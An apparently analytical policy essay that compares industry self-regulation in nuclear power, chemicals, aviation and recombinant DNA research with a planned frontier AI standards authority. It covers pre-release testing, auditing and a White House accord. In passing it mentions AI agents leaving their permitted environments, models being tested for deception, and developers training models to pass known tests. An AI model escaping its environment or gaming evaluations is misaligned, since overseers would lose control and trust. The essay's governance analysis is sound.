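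Having plenty of data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other around the same airport more than 15,000 times since late 2021. These incidents were already on record, but nobody had moved the helicopter route. An AI body that collects incident reports would need to assign a named person to follow up each pattern by a deadline.

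### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some worried they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses.

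The pause held until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety measures that were stricter for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. No laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed rules for everyone who received its money.

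The 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI training asked for a pause about as long as the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, but no developer paused. The obvious difference is that the signatories of the 1974 letter included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique and had the most to gain from continuing, while most of those who signed in 2023 had no large training run to stop.

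Breaking the moratorium also brought little benefit. Scientists compete mainly for credit, which they get by publishing. Anyone who did a forbidden experiment would have had to keep it secret and get no credit, or publish it and be noticed by journals, colleagues and funders. By contrast, an AI developer can earn money from a secret training run without telling anyone how it made the model.

Scientists also gave up little by observing the moratorium. Few laboratories could do the experiments, they could continue most of their other work, and everyone knew that a conference would soon decide what came next. There was no biotechnology industry yet; Boyer co-founded its first major company, Genentech, in 1976.

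The record is less encouraging after money and closer competition came in. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing with other groups to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. The scientists later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The breach was minor and harmed nobody, but it happened within three years of the letter.

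The case is good evidence that competitors can keep a promise to stop, but not that stopping made anyone safer. The experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years.

### What AI has in common with these industries

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can be important in AI because the companies have the expertise and resources. INPO's borrowed operators and the airlines' pooled data both support this. But aviation and nuclear power are two of the most tightly regulated industries, and Simpson and colleagues chose them because industry groups had been key to improving safety there. The chemical industry also had expertise and resources, but its programme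 did not reduce pollution. Two of the paper's seven recommendations are for national regulators, so Simpson and colleagues don't seem to expect industry groups to manage alone.

The table compares the conditions in which the four schemes worked or failed with those in AI.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Aviation | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one accident hurt everyone? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
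| Who can punish a breach? | a regulator that can close plants | nobody, for the codes themselves | a regulator that can ground airlines | funders | few authorities, mainly in the EU |
| How do members compete? | little in the 1980s | on price and products | on price and service | for credit | on capability and speed |
| How fast does the technology change? | slowly | slowly | slowly | fast | very fast |
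| What can outsiders measure? | unplanned shutdowns | toxic emissions | deaths per flight | published experiments | nothing agreed |

AI clearly meets the first condition. The break-in at Hugging Face led to demands for new rules on every developer, not only on OpenAI. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill made the same point about drilling, writing that an industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). But the chemical industry met this condition too. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to found a self-policing body, but it can just as easily lead them to improve the industry's image instead of its conduct.

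The most serious difference is that AI lacks a strong regulator. In nuclear power and aviation, a company that ignored its peers risked losing its right to operate, and biologists depended on public grants. FINRA, the model for the planned AI standards body, also has a government agency behind it. A frontier developer in the United States that ignored its peers would currently face mostly bad publicity. The four cases suggest that a voluntary body without official backing should concentrate on dangers its members already want to avoid. Four cases are too few to prove that such a body needs backing, and Responsible Care may have reduced accidents without it.

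Companies can cooperate on safety even when they compete. Airlines compete fiercely and still share safety data. In the 1980s, a nuclear utility in Pennsylvania couldn't take customers from one in Illinois, so it lost nothing by lending its best operators as inspectors. Many American reactors began to sell power in competitive markets around 2000, and the economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that their safety did not get worse. A reactor earns money only while it is running, and most safety failures stop it, so its owner has a financial reason to keep it safe. Careful testing of an AI model, by contrast, delays its earnings, so the problem for AI is the pressure to release models quickly rather than competition in general.

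AI changes so quickly that INPO would be hard to copy directly. INPO's standards can stay useful for years because a reactor changes little in two years. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* argues that financial markets, where risks also change quickly, are a better source of techniques than slow-moving industries. That is right about schedules and checklists but less true of incentives, since explaining a bad rating to competitors would be just as unpleasant for an executive in a fast-changing industry. Inspectors could also look at what changes slowly inside a developer, such as who can delay a launch and whether staff report problems.

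Measurement may be the easiest problem to address. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law made every plant publish its emissions, including plants outside the programme. They think self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate companies and impose penalties. An AI body could begin with a few measures defined the same way at every company, such as how often agents leave their permitted environment per million hours of use, and how long staff take to stop them. The developers would have to agree on what counts as leaving, and evaluators would have to check the figures. Otherwise, the company that reported most honestly would look the worst.

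Insurers could do part of the missing regulator's job. If they refused to cover developers that failed inspections, or charged them much more, a bad report would cost a developer money even if the public never saw it. An insurer that sets this condition on its own also runs less antitrust risk than rivals that agree to boycott a competitor. This would work only if developers needed the insurance, as reactor owners do because the law requires it.

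## What would the planned standards authority do, and who would stay outside it?

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no regulator above it, although Demis Hassabis's original proposal included one. Nuclear operators and airlines also police one another, but they do so under regulators that can shut them down.

### From a federal watchdog to a private plan

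In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis asked the United States to create a standards body under federal supervision. It would test the most capable models for dangerous skills such as hacking, and for signs of deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis expected developers to help write the early tests, but wanted the body to later write its own and keep them from developers, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

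Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He wanted a majority of the board to be independent, and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. Sam Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", as Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* reports. Dario Amodei preferred a government agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models.

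Developers had a recent reason to want clear rules. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure.

But in May, President Trump had dropped even a voluntary scheme, an order that would have given the government up to 90 days' access to the most powerful models before release. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, feared the voluntary review could one day become mandatory. Newspapers also reported calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but Musk and Meta said the two men had spoken to Trump only after he made his decision. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* cites unnamed sources who blame Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, and one who says OpenAI supported the order. Hassabis's essay openly planned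 for the step from voluntary to mandatory that Sacks feared, so it was likely to meet the same opposition.

In August, the administration was circulating a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled. By early September, the White House was considering two designs for an industry-run regulator, and Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump about it (Constantin 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, which makes the private authority the companies' second choice.

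### What the authority would do

The fullest public account of the plan is a Chinese summary of The Information's September report, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests by third parties before developers release a model;
- writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- specifying how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
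- accrediting auditing organisations and individual auditors.

Putting earlier promises into practice may be the most useful of these jobs. Twenty companies have joined the Seoul commitments, but only twelve had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. For example, a company that has promised to test for hacking skills can now decide that ten attempts by one engineer are enough. The authority could specify which test to run, how many attempts the model gets, and the score at which the developer must add safeguards.

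The planners have not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models, but some members of the working group doubt that it has enough resources and want additional tests. If the two bodies divided the work badly, a developer might have to prepare the same model for both, or each body might assume that the other was testing for a particular danger.

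The working group has discussed several possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, who worked on technology policy for Trump and Biden respectively, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg. The companies have already approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well, but Barnes would advise a body that might accredit her own organisation, and Christiano has ties to one of the companies it would judge.

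No report explains how the authority would be funded. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry. If the authority ran its own tests, the Frontier Model Forum's $3 million a year would pay for few of them. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator on which the plan is modeled, spends more than $1 billion a year.

None of the three companies had announced the authority's launch by early December. OpenAI's statement and The Information's reporting described only a plan, though some news aggregators described the authority as already launched in early autumn. One person who has worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubts that a new organisation would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public concern.

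The authority's reported jobs also don't include coordinating a slowdown, which Hassabis wanted his proposed body to be able to do. In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits on capability that developers would not cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reports that the limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid models below a certain figure.

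Perplexity is easy to measure, but developers would need someone to choose the text and keep it secret. They would also have to correct for differences in how their models divide text into pieces. A larger problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, which is presumably why Pachocki also wants "other measurements". He didn't set an initial limit or a date. Altman endorsed the proposal, and the planned authority would be an obvious place to work out the numbers.

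### What FINRA has that the authority would lack

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | yes, if they are brokers dealing with the public, with few exceptions | not at first; later, to deploy a frontier model in the US | no |
| Who supervises it? | the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | the federal government | nobody |
| What can it do to an offender? | fine it, suspend it or expel it from the business | eventually keep its model off the US market | not set out |

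FINRA can impose large fines. In 2021 it ordered the share-trading company Robinhood to pay $57 million in fines and about $13 million to customers, for failures that included misleading them. Robinhood could have appealed to the SEC and then to a court, but it could not have resigned from FINRA and kept running its brokerage business.

Congress allowed brokers to form self-regulating associations in 1938. Membership was voluntary until 1983, when Congress made it compulsory for nearly all brokers. But the 1938 law let an association forbid its members to give outsiders the trade discounts they gave each other, which made staying outside expensive. FINRA's predecessor therefore recruited most of the industry even while membership was voluntary.

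An AI authority that told its members to charge outsiders more would be organising a boycott, and no statute would protect it. FINRA also benefits here from government supervision, because courts have sometimes held that securities self-regulators are immune from antitrust claims over rules that the SEC supervises. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can't expect that immunity for a body that no government agency supervises.

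### Failing a test, or leaving

Suppose a member submits a model 30 days before its launch, and testers find that it will help anyone break into a hospital network. The authority could report the fault privately and offer to retest the model. If the member did nothing, the authority could refuse to certify the model, publish the result, warn governments and finally expel the member. Without a law or a contract, none of these steps would prevent the launch.

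A contract could add a penalty. In the worked example of a race, a body that caught half of the hasty developers needed a penalty of at least 58 to make care the best choice whatever rivals did. If testing before release caught nine in ten, a penalty of 33 would be enough. That is still a third of the prize, and a company would be unlikely to pay it after a bad result. It might agree to pay a deposit when it joins, before it knows whether it will ever fail. Competition law would probably be more likely to allow a rule that members forfeit the deposit for hiding a test result than a rule that they forfeit it for launching a product.

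A member that expects to fail a test could also resign first. FINRA can still discipline a company for two years after it resigns. The authority could do something similar by contract, for example by requiring members to give six months' notice and complete any test they have begun. Without such terms, it could at most announce that the company had left with a test pending.

A threat to leave would carry more weight in a small group than at FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member companies and doesn't depend on any one of them. If three companies founded the authority and shared its costs equally, one departure would cut its budget by a third. The other two might also see less reason to restrain themselves. Each founder could press the authority to be lenient by threatening to leave. Having more members or collecting several years' funding in advance would reduce this problem.

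### The companies outside

METR found that twelve companies had published frameworks. Nine of them are not among the authority's three founders, and the membership rules are still undecided. An outsider could make members less willing to hold back, depending on how far behind them it is and how long they have to wait.

Suppose members hold each finished model for eight weeks of tests. An outsider that is 12 weeks behind still launches four weeks after them, but one that is only five weeks behind launches three weeks before them. This delay doesn't grow from one model to the next, because members can build the next model while testers examine the current one. Pauses in development add up, so after two eight-week pauses, the outsider that began 12 weeks behind is four weeks ahead. An authority that only tests models can therefore tolerate more outsiders than one that also asks its members to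 stop work.

#### Meta

Zuckerberg wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products. The planners don't expect to include Meta in the first round of assessments, though its models could fall under the authority's standards if they became capable enough. There is a serious risk of Meta free-riding because it has the money to catch up quickly while others wait. Its absence would matter less during a month of testing than during a long pause. Meta already shares information about vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, so it might accept the authority's incident rules even if it refused the authority's tests.

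#### xAI

No report names xAI as a founder of the authority. Musk should be easier to recruit than Zuckerberg, since he has proposed cross-testing and so accepts outside testing in principle. If he stayed out, members would have reason to worry, because xAI's record suggests that public criticism would have little effect on it.

#### Open-weight developers

Hassabis wanted the same rules for open and closed models, but the planners expect to leave many open-weight developers out of the first round. Testing before release is especially important for open-weight models because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have today's hacking abilities, along with far more serious biological and nuclear ones. If he is right, members can't prevent the spread of these abilities for long by withholding their own models. A short delay is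 still worthwhile because it would give banks and hospitals a few months to repair their software, but that is a weak reason to delay indefinitely.

#### Smaller companies

Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. The developers of these models can't overtake the leaders during a short delay, so exempting them hardly makes members less willing to wait. The authority would have to watch for small companies that improve quickly, since one might cross the threshold between benchmark updates.

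#### Chinese developers

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why foreign companies would submit to an American body. The only incentive Hassabis offered was access to the US market, which the private authority can't grant or deny. China has instead called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, and none of METR's twelve companies is Chinese.

The American government may remove Chinese developers' incentive to submit their models for certification. In August, the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, over the objections of Nvidia and other companies (Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*). Developers would have a reason to submit their models if certification let them into the market, but they would gain nothing by passing a test if they were banned anyway.

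Members will probably keep citing China as their main reason not to slow down. That is a fair argument against long pauses if Chinese developers are only a few months behind. It is a much weaker argument against 30 days of testing, unless the gap has shrunk to a few weeks.

### Would it keep challengers out?

李 reports that some people in the industry fear the authority would make it harder for rivals, particularly open-weight developers, to compete or to help write the standards. Aidan Gomez of Cohere goes further and alleges a "cartel". The defence is that the authority would cover only the most capable models, so start-ups would have no paperwork. Any organisation whose models reached the benchmarks would qualify as a frontier developer, a status Hassabis expects to bring prestige.

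This answers the complaint for companies far behind the frontier, but not for one about to catch up. Suppose tests and audits cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. The smaller company would have to start paying just when it became a threat to the authority's founders, who would have chosen the benchmarks. Setting fees in proportion to revenue would remove much of this disadvantage.

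Hassabis wants the body to update the benchmarks as AI improves. If the threshold rises with the best models, a model that was at the frontier two years ago becomes exempt, although it can still do whatever made people worry about it. If the threshold stays fixed, almost every developer will eventually cross it. The authority could use a rising threshold for its expensive general tests and fixed thresholds for a few specific dangers, such as helping an untrained person make a pathogen, so a small company would have to run only a few cheap tests.

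As long as membership is voluntary, a challenger can ignore the authority and go on selling. It would face a real barrier only if governments, insurers or large customers began to demand a certificate. That demand would also make the founders' rules effective against a careless outsider. So challengers' ability to vote on the authority's standards and appeal its decisions matters more as the authority gains power.

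### The White House accord

The accord that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed on 29 September 2026 solves the membership problem better than the planned authority, but requires less of its members. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Zuckerberg suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign.

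The signatories promised four layers of control, as described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and later White House statements. Each company adopts internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee check that the company follows them. No signatory has to wait for another or meet a shared standard, which fits Zuckerberg's view that every company should look after its own products.

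On 3 December, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would introduce the controls, which should stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". They also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. Outsiders will find it hard to judge an auditor's quality, because each company can choose its own auditor and the accord doesn't define a passing result.

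The planned authority would fill that gap if it accredited the auditors and told them what to test. Meta and xAI might then have to meet its standards without joining it, but only if they agreed to use its accredited auditors, since the accord lets them hire others. The government has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate its policy. The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February and could recommend common standards for the audits, though the president has described the whole approach as corporate "self-policing".

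### Laws that could give the standards force

The European Union already has an optional code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, but they must comply with the AI Act whether or not they follow the code. Following it is one accepted way to show compliance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or have it recalled. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but still has to obey the Act. A company therefore gains little by leaving the code, whereas the planned authority can't by itself remove the advantage of staying outside.

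American states could also give the authority's standards some legal force. Illinois's audit requirement gives developers a legal reason to hire auditors, and California's new register should make it easier to see who the auditors are. If a state accepted only audits that followed the authority's standards, developers would have to meet those standards to do business there. The state should then also supervise the authority, because otherwise it would be giving legal power to a group of the companies being audited.

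Australian officials could also borrow the authority's definitions and tests for their planned regulator, if they exist by the time the officials draft the law. Besides independent evaluation and incident reporting, the duties Piper Alderman lists include maintaining security controls, managing serious risks and publishing safety frameworks. The government still has to decide what an evaluation must include, and whether to define a frontier company by computing power, capability, revenue or something else. A developer could avoid the Australian rules by leaving the country, but few could afford to leave the United States or the European Union.

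The founders still say they want government involvement. In September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry practices developed alongside government oversight, to prevent a "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections make Congress more likely to consider new federal rules, and do Rosario reports that some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee dedicated to AI policy. But Trump opposes broad restrictions. Congress could make membership compulsory, as it did for brokers, but until Trump's term ends in January 2029 it would need his consent or two-thirds majorities in both houses.
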